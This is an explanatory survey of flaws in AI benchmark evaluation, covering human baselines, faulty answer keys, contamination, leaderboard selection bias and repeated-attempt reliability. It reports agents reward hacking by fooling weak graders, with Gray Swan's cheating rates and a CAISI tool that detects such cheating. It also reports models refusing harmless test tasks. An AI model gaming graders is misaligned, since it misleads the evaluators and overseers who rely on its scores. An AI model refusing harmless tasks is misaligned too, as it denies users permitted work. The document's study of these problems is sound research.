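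For a time the site listed Claude Fable as the best model, with 81.9%, but still below the human average. That average came from nine people, so the strength of the comparison depends on how much their scores varied. If the standard deviation was 10 points, the standard error of their mean would be 10/√9, or 3.3 points. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.31 rather than the usual 1.96, because a spread estimated from nine scores is itself uncertain. The interval would therefore extend 7.7 points either way, from about 76% to 91%, which includes the model's score.

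The 10 points are an assumption, but a reasonable one. Even if all nine people had the same ability, the luck of drawing 25 questions would give their scores a standard deviation of about 7.4 points.

Claude Fable's score of 81.9% is well inside the interval around the human score, so the test never showed that the model was worse than people. The test's makers have since removed the claim that people lead. Tabbit listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% in September 2026, but that score is also inside the interval, so it does not show that models have overtaken people. With the same spread of scores, narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would require testing about 100 people.

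A small panel is enough when the gap between people and models is wide. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), twenty paid annotators answered questions about pictures and video clips, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why someone stopped running after a bus. The annotators wrote free-form answers, as the models did, and scored 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models in October 2026, scored 53.6%. With the same assumed spread of 10 points, the interval around the human mean would be about 5 points either way, far smaller than the gap of nearly 40 points. Tools helped the models, but the best combination of model and scaffold reached only 59.3% on a subset of the tasks.

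The choice of questions is a bigger concern than the number of people. Human authors wrote 3,466 tasks, and Guo and colleagues kept the 522 that passed three rounds of review, in which reviewers had to agree unanimously on the answer. This removed ambiguous questions and also those on which sensible people disagree, which helped to ensure a high human score. Guo and colleagues accept part of this point, since they treat the questions about people's beliefs and intentions as measures of agreement with the annotators. The human score of 93.1% shows how people do on questions that other people found clear-cut, and does not mean that people read 93% of everyday scenes correctly. Models' many failures on these questions are still informative.

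### The conditions of the test

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) checked 115 human baselines against a list of good practices drawn largely from measurement theory, and found the usual methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of "super-human" performance. Typical faults were small or unrepresentative samples, differences between the tests people and models took, and missing information about who took part.

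"Human performance" can refer to very different groups, and none of the three panels described here represents the average person. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) reports results from ten graduate-student volunteers, who were assigned subjects they were good at and worked without tools. *Do You See Me* (2025) used seven people between 25 and 35 with no history of vision disorders, who each spent about 70 minutes on the test. According to *VISTA*, the human score for BabyVision, another visual test, came from sixteen adults who all had at least a bachelor's degree.

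Whether a model beats the human baseline can depend on how people were tested, even when the people and questions are the same. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people on 960 questions about images under different viewing conditions. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right, while those who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and only six beat the second. Benchmark makers would not deliberately limit people to a glimpse, but readers usually can't check what procedure they used. Of 101 reports introducing visual benchmarks that the paper reviewed, 52 had no human baseline and only one stated a time limit for its human participants.

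Kang and colleagues' own test also shows how a procedure can make people look worse than they are. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%. Their participants scored at most 60.6%, although they had only two options to choose from. The images were a fixed size and nobody could zoom in, so some of the details may have been too small to see.

A human reference score also depends on how hard the people were trying. Collins, in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, went back to the data from a study in which evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions over those of physicians. The physicians' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211, and some of the physicians' replies were curt. Such a comparison can show that ChatGPT's answers are better than the ones people actually received, but not that ChatGPT is better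 than a physician who is trying hard.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found that the reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few altogether.

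### When only the score is superhuman

Even a fair comparison with a large panel would not measure the ability exactly. Abilities that go together in people don't always go together in models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had settled an open conjecture in mathematics, scored so low on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games that OpenAI looked for an explanation. The scaffold was partly responsible. Two settings that let the model retain its reasoning and manage long histories tripled its score, so a poor score can also understate an ability.

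Models and people also fail on different questions. In Kang and colleagues' tests, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people missed even with unlimited viewing time. For the stronger models, these were mainly questions about small details. Individual models also missed as many as 353 questions that people got right. A model can score higher than people on average and still fail at things that almost anyone can do, and someone who relies on it for those things will not find it superhuman. Training can widen the gap between a model's score and its abilities. A commentary in University of Sydney (2026) argues that people build understanding when they study for a test, whereas optimising a model for a benchmark may improve little except its score.

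Human baselines are worth keeping because even a rough one provides information that no other target can. It shows that people can answer the questions, which is all that some makers intended. Kang and colleagues say this was the only purpose of the published scores they could not reproduce. A human baseline also gives model scores a point of comparison. Without the twenty annotators, nobody could tell whether 53.6% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* reflected weak models or impossible questions. Rough baselines do harm when people treat them as finish lines and announce that a model has crossed one by two points.

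Cost is a weaker reason for using small panels than it used to be, at least when the target is ordinary people's performance. A panel of 100 would cost about $13,000 before bonuses at ARC-AGI-3's rate of about $130 a session. That is about half of the roughly $26,000 ARC Prize spent on a single evaluation of GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting in the standard scaffold.

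## Audits of questions, answer keys and graders

A score can be no more accurate than the answer key or tests behind it, and researchers have audited several well-known benchmarks and found faults in their keys or tests. An audit may cover a benchmark's questions and answers, its grader's decisions, or the paper in which its makers describe their methods.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

For their review, Bean and colleagues audited papers. They started with 46,114 from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model discarded those that did not seem to introduce a benchmark of model capabilities. A team of 29 experts then checked the remaining 522, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

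Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. People understand "harmlessness", for example, in many ways. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a request in plain English. Another 28.5% used only constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe.

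The review found that 27% of benchmarks took some of their items from whatever data was easy to get, and 12.3% took all of them from such data. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

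Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure, and far fewer used statistical methods to compare results. Nearly every paper had a weakness, but that doesn't necessarily make the scores wrong. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, although its makers had published no analysis of models' errors.

The review's percentages are less exact than they look, because the experts often disagreed. Two reviewers read each paper in a random sample of 46, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also covered only conference papers, so it left out many benchmarks that companies release themselves. The automatic screening may have discarded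 some relevant papers too.

### Errors in answer keys

Finding a wrong answer in the key usually requires someone to work through the question again. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), annotators did this for part of MMLU, labelling each faulty question with its type of error and checking it against the original source where they could find one. The researchers also tried to correct the errors automatically, which proved difficult even when they supplied the type of error.

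About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, and the share is higher in its harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the exam with questions from nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted.

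Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. A short-answer question went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions for human review. Reviewers with graduate degrees suggested improvements in a first round, and organisers and reviewers approved the final selection in a second. The published set has 2,500 questions.

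These reviewers did not have to check every answer in full, and they spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its own agents and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

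One disputed question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it had ever existed, that it would probably be a solid, and that published tables of terrestrial noble gases do not include it. A model that ruled out oganesson for these reasons would be marked wrong.

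Scale AI responded with its own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Counting every question that at least one expert disputed would have raised the figure to 25%, so much of the gap between the two audits may come from the rule for calling an answer faulty. Even 18% is nearly three times MMLU's error rate.

### Why filtering for hard questions concentrates errors

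Part of the explanation is the rule that models must fail a question before it can enter the benchmark. Suppose that specialists submit 10,000 questions and that 500 of them, or 5%, have a wrong answer in the key. If a model solves 80% of the 9,500 sound questions, the filter removes 7,600 of them and leaves 1,900. All 500 faulty questions remain, because the model's answers to them do not match the key even when they are correct. The filtered set has 2,400 questions, and about 21% of them are faulty.

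In general, if a share f of the candidates is faulty and the model solves a share s of the sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s)). This share rises as the model improves. If the model solved 95% of the sound questions, only 475 of them would remain beside the 500 faulty ones, and more than half of the benchmark would be faulty. Human review can lower the share. If reviewers removed half of the faulty questions in the first example and kept all the sound ones, it would fall to about 12%.

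The calculation assumes that a model never matches a wrong key. Sometimes it will, perhaps because it makes the same mistake as the question's writer, and these matches lower the faulty share. The calculation also assumes that errors are equally common in easy and hard questions. If specialists make more mistakes when they write about obscure subjects, the true share is higher.

A later audit provides a partial test of this explanation. Faulty questions pass the filter whether they are easy or hard, so once corrected, they should be easier for models than the rest of the benchmark. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of all 2,500 questions by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba. Experts accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because nobody could settle whether they were valid. Some revisions changed only the worked solution,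 which plays no part in the score, so the 668 are not necessarily the only questions that had correct answers.

Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. In the table, "revised questions" are those where the team changed the problem or the final answer.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after |
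|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

After the corrections, every model did better on the revised questions than on the full set, as the filtering explanation predicts. The table also gives a rough idea of how many errors affected scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the revised questions and about 10 on the full set. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the revised questions make up about a quarter of the set, close to the 21% in the example.

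This evidence is weaker because the auditors used leading models' results on the questions to help find errors and check repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but the process may still have favoured answers that models tend to give, which would raise scores on the revised questions apart from any gain from fixing errors.

Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the top score in April 2026 was 44.7%. Errors in the answer key probably account for part of the shortfall. If a fifth to a quarter of the questions are faulty, even a model that made no mistakes would score closer to 75 or 80% than to 100%. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines benchmark results into an index, replaced the test with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Its methodology page now lists the original as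 a legacy evaluation.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

More careful checking at the start would help, but it does not catch everything. SWE-bench Verified itself came from an audit. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the project's code, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers independently reviewing each one, and kept 500.

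OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

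The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests only pass if a function is named `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests check for work that the description leaves out. For example, one task's tests cover three faults when its description mentions only one, in a mathematical function.

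The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones o3 found difficult. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the full 500, though the true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The rate is high among difficult tasks for the same reason that the filter in Humanity's Last Exam concentrates flawed questions. As models improve and solve more of the sound tasks, flawed ones make up a growing share of those left.

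If none of the 82 flawed tasks were solvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with the help of details memorized during training. OpenAI then found signs of contamination in its own models and those of two other companies. Because of the flawed tests and the contamination, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

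OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people compare coding models, but it was criticising a benchmark it had created, and it published examples of the flawed tests for others to check. Its evidence is a good reason to ignore small differences between scores near 80%, but a weaker reason to dismiss earlier progress. Flaws in 16% of the tasks could not alone explain a rise from 40% to 75%, for example, although contamination might explain some of it.

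### Graders for agents

A grader can also accept work that it should reject. This is a particular risk with agents, because the grading program often has to check the state of a computer system after many steps instead of comparing one answer with a key. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for such benchmarks, which covers whether a task requires the ability it is meant to test and whether the grader's result matches what the agent achieved.

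Applying the checklist to existing benchmarks showed that some scores were too high and others too low. KernelBench asks models to write small, fast programs for graphics chips, but its tests covered too few unusual inputs, so the reported rate of correct programs was about 31% too high. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer. Some of the websites it used changed after its makers wrote the grader, which then marked some successful work as failed, and scores in the web browsing section were about 28% too low. Even a program that passes well-made tests may not be good enough for a project's maintainers to accept.

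Agents may also exploit a weak grader by satisfying the scoring system without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives the share of runs in which each model's agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 computing environments and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

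The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates. Google's newer models did better, with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. With only 25 scenarios, the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) means little, but the difference between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be explained by Gray Swan's choice of scenarios.

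These rates show that evaluators cannot assume all models will treat a weak grader the same way. They do not measure how much cheating has inflated scores on any other benchmark, because that depends on how many opportunities to cheat its tasks offer and how often cheating gets past its grader.

### Faults and the order of models

Audits are good at showing that faults exist, and a careful audit can estimate how common they are. Measuring how much the faults change the ranking of models is much harder. Suppose two models would score 60% and 50% with a correct answer key, but a fifth of the answers in the key are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly and neither model ever matches a wrong answer, the scores fall to 48% and 40%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the ranking stays the same.

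The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam raised every model's score by about 8 to 12 points and left the ranking on the full set unchanged. But the errors did not affect all models equally. GPT-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 5.6 points before the corrections and by 3.5 afterwards, and on the revised questions alone it moved from third place to first. Two models that started closer together could have changed places on the full set as well. This evidence covers only one benchmark and seven models. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified did not rescore models without the flawed tasks, so it does not show whether removing them would change the ranking.

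Cheating is more likely to change the models' ranking, because models differ so much in how often they cheat. If two agents can each complete half of a benchmark's tasks honestly, but one also fools the grader on a fifth of the rest, the cheater will score 60% and the other 50%. Readers could not tell why from the scores alone. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, has built a tool that searches the transcripts of its past evaluations for signs of cheating. Outsiders can check for cheating this way only if the evaluator publishes the transcripts.

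## Retests with new questions and repeated attempts

A benchmark with a perfect answer key can still overstate a model's ability if the model has already seen the questions. Researchers check for this by writing new questions with the same method as the old ones, or by repeating or rewording the old ones. If the score falls, the model may have memorised answers, but the new questions may also be harder. Much of the work in a good retest goes into telling these explanations apart.

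### New test sets for ImageNet and GSM8K

By 2019 researchers had been tuning their models on ImageNet's test pictures for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new set of 10,000 test pictures for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took photographs of a similar age from Flickr, the site that supplied the originals, and hired workers on the same online platform to label them under the same instructions. Every model did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

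A fall like this can come from chance in the choice of pictures, from models having adapted to the old pictures, or from the new pictures being harder. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one point either way. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. If adaptation were the cause, newer models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had more years of tuning. Instead, the better models lost slightly less, and the order of the models hardly changed. A model's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points. Two models that scored 60% and 80% on the old pictures would score about 46% and 69% on the new ones, and the gap between them would grow from 20 points to 22.

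This suggests that the new pictures were harder. When the researchers used only the easiest of their candidate pictures, they recovered the original scores almost exactly. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) later found a flaw in how the researchers had matched the two sets. They had used the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed its category, but that share is only an estimate. Some unclear pictures probably got in because the workers who happened to see them were generous, which would make the new set harder than intended.

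Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did the same for GSM8K. Annotators at Scale AI wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The company matched the new problems to the old ones in number of steps and size of answers, then tested the match with people. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Others, working under a time limit, solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old.

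The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models scored lower on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing. With about a thousand problems in each set and scores near 80%, sampling error alone can produce a gap of about 3 points in either direction. That is too small to explain an 8-point drop, but it could explain a drop of a point or two in a single model.

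Memorisation was probably part of the cause. The models most likely to generate the text of GSM8K's problems tended to lose the most points on the new ones, although this accounted for only about a third of the variation in their ranks. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models can reason, but less well than their GSM8K scores suggest.

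### Contamination and training on similar tasks

Contamination means that benchmark items or their answers are in a model's training data. A developer can avoid it completely and still prepare a model for the test by training it on similar tasks, much as a student can work through past exam papers without seeing the real one. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) accept such training as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that it can distort comparisons between models.

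*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes checking 1,535 training tasks for command-line agents against 3,251 benchmark items to find copies, near-copies and close paraphrases. This kind of check guards against contamination, but the model will still have been trained on many tasks similar to those in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

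Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much such practice matters in 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training, using multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant. Models trained with more computation still scored higher, so the extra training had not simply made all the models equal.

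A second experiment helps to rule out memorised answers. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage under this method, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the same answers as lettered options, as MMLU does. The questions had not changed, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple-choice tests.

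Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found similar evidence about training methods meant to improve reasoning. They tested mathematics models that other groups had built from one base model, Qwen2.5-Math. By their makers' figures, these models led the base model by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel familiarised all the models with the task, first with one solved example and then with the benchmark's own questions, rewarding each answer that agreed with the majority of the model's attempts. The lead almost vanished. Training on half of the questions worked about equally well for the other half, so the models had not just learned the particular test questions. One exception, a model trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its advantage. All the models in the main comparison were small, so the result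 may not apply to the leading systems.

Whether this kind of practice should count depends on the claim being made. Someone who wants a model to solve school mathematics problems has no reason to care how it learned to. But if a developer says that a new training method produces better reasoners, and the difference in scores disappears when the models being compared get equal practice, the scores no longer support the claim.

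### What a lower score proves

Some recent retests reword old questions. *HARDEN* (2026) describes a program that rewrites questions about finance, medicine and contracts to make them harder while keeping the correct answer the same. The rewrites lowered the accuracy of three Qwen models by 16% to 36% on average, depending on the benchmark, and the largest model did about as badly as the smallest. The program searches for rewrites that cause errors, so its results show that such questions exist but give little evidence of how often users would ask them or whether the models had memorised the originals.

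*CleanScore* (2026) argues that a change in a model's score can show that the score is fragile but cannot by itself show why. Its audit, which followed a rule fixed in advance, found no sign that exposure to the questions had raised scores. But the method compares original questions with paraphrases, so it would miss a model that had learned an answer well enough to recognise the question when reworded.

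It is unclear how much of a coding benchmark score comes from recall. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that people who call such a benchmark contaminated may mean that the solutions were available for training, that the agent could find them during the test, or that the testing software gave them to the agent. The paper discusses an earlier finding that models are much better at naming the file that needs changing on SWE-bench Verified, whose scores OpenAI has stopped reporting, than on projects outside it. This suggests recall, but the finding came without a margin of error, and the other projects may be harder to navigate.

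*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) instead gives a model the same problem in several separate sessions. A model that works out a repair should write it somewhat differently each time, whereas one that has memorized the repair should keep producing the same code. Each of nine problems received a score for signs of recall, and the three classed as contaminated all scored higher than the other six. If the scores were unrelated to the classification, this split would occur by chance once in 84 times. Some of the memorized repairs were so exact that they worked even when the model had not been shown the project's code. Nine problems are enough to show that models can recall repairs, but far too few to estimate how much this raises their scores.

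Keeping a test private only partly prevents contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and finds that a private test set deals with one of them. It doesn't stop an agent from coming across an answer during the test, for instance. However, the boundaries between the kinds are unclear, as two outside coders who applied the scheme often disagreed.

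### Rankings against measurements

Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that model rankings carry over to new data better than accuracy figures do, and Recht and colleagues' result is one of his main pieces of evidence. Hardt has also worked on several of the retests of language models. His argument would explain how ImageNet could guide research for years even though researchers broke the textbook rule against reusing test data.

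Hardt doubts that the argument extends to language models, because companies train them on different data. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau. This is the share of model pairs that come out in the same order on two benchmarks minus the share that come out in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks typically ordered about a quarter of model pairs differently. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks was only slightly higher, at 0.55.

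After every model had received the same training for each benchmark, average agreement rose to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore came from unequal preparation. The rankings after this training are useful to a company that plans to train a model further for its own purposes. Most people use a model without training it further, so the earlier, less stable rankings are the relevant ones for them. The study also left out models with more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it did not test the leading systems.

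When a leaderboard ranks models by their average place across tasks, adding a new model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two. A's average place is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Now a weak model C enters. It comes last on the three tasks that A won, but on the other two it finishes between B and A. A's average place falls to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Averaging scores instead of places avoids this, but then the result depends on whether a point means the same on every task.

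Small changes in the test can also reorder models. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the prompt's format alone changed the rankings. Hardt's argument holds up well for image classifiers trained on the same data. For language models, a large lead on one benchmark is decent evidence about which model is better at that kind of task, but the order of models a few points apart may reflect practice or formatting.

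### Goodhart's law and Chatbot Arena

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version makes a stronger claim, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." ImageNet is a counterexample, since years of fierce competition left its ranking of models largely intact. GSM8K fits the claim better. Zhang, Da and colleagues also tested some little-known models from near the top of a public leaderboard, and many did substantially worse on the new problems.

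*Leaderboard Incentives* models developers as players competing for benchmark scores and proves that, under current benchmarks, this game has no Nash equilibrium. This means some developer can always do better by adjusting its training to the test while the others change nothing. If the evaluator gives every model the same tuning before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the models are ranked by their underlying quality.

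Another way to raise a score is to take the test many times and publish the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website that runs contests between two anonymous models. Visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Using data on about two million contests, the paper found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and withhold the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

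Picking the highest-rated of many versions inflates its rating even if all of them are equally good. If 27 equally good versions each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, picking the best of ten versions raised the top rating by about 100 points, enough to win 64% of votes against a model that was previously its equal. With a standard error of 10 points, luck would add only about 15 points for ten versions, so most of a 100-point gain would have to reflect real differences in how much voters liked them. Choosing the version people prefer is ordinary product development if customers then get that version, but Chatbot Arena's rules did not guarantee that they would.

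The companies that tested most also received the most data. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with openly available weights shared about 30%. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts like those on the site. This is also training on the test task, though the experiment did not measure how much the data would raise a model's rating on the site itself.

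LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed the paper. It said that any company could submit more models, so the process was not unfair just because one company chose to test more than another. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models that nobody could use. The first point addresses the complaint about access, at least if smaller companies knew they could submit more models. Neither point removes the bias from choosing the best score, which arises no matter how many companies do it. Several of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they disclosed this and it does not affect the statistical argument.

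### Succeeding every time

Repeating the same questions can also show how dependable a model is. If a model succeeds on 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.1⁴) but a 65.6% chance of succeeding in all four (0.9⁴).

| Success on one attempt | At least one of 4 | All 4 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 18.5% |
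| 97% | over 99.99% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96.1% | 85.1% |

These figures depend heavily on the attempts being independent. A model that always solves nine questions in ten and never solves the tenth also has a 90% success rate, but it would score 90% in every column because repeating the attempts would not change its results.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, tested 18 models on tasks that most people find easy. One task shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout but keep the logic. Each model attempted every prompt six times. From these results, the researchers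 calculated the chance that a model would get 16 out of 16 right if it attempted each prompt in a family four times.

The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They got all 16 attempts at a prompt right 85.8% of the time on average, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, a success rate of about 97% would have given only about 61%, so the failures must cluster on certain prompts. Astra is an extreme case. It was right on 97.8% of single attempts and got all four attempts at a prompt right 97.5% of the time, so nearly all its failures were on the same few prompts, where asking again would rarely help.

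The models ranked in much the same order under the stricter measure, but the gaps between them were wider. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind when all 16 attempts had to succeed. About 4 of those points came from refusals, which the researchers counted as failures because the tasks were harmless.

A model may fail one variant of a family because that variant is harder, not because the model is inconsistent. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. The researchers had checked that variant and found it sound.

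The figures also don't show that models are less dependable than people. Four people answered each original prompt, and on the prompts the researchers kept, 90.8% of individual answers were right, which is below the top models' single-attempt scores. The researchers didn't test whether a person could give 16 correct answers in a row. People and models found different things hard. Among the candidate prompts, people were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled to count objects and read text in pictures, which people found easy. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from low to high increased its 16-attempt score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

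Everyday requests would probably produce fewer failures, because the researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five existing models had failed it at least once. They chose the variants in a similar way. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts, so the selection did not target those models directly, but newer models may well have the same weaknesses as older ones.

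## Statistical studies that combine many benchmarks

Even a benchmark with sound questions can become saturated within months. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, early in 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the model of that name. A chart of these scores would show a steep climb in 2026 but almost nothing about the models of 2023, which would all have scored near zero, and it has little room left for future models. Researchers have therefore tried to combine scores from many benchmarks into one record that covers a longer period.

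### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-only benchmarks, taken mostly from 61 reports by large AI developers and from widely cited papers. For each benchmark, they recorded 14 properties, such as its age, its number of items and whether its test questions are public.

The study measured saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap. If the result is R, the saturation index is e^(−R²), which is 1 when the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counted as highly saturated.

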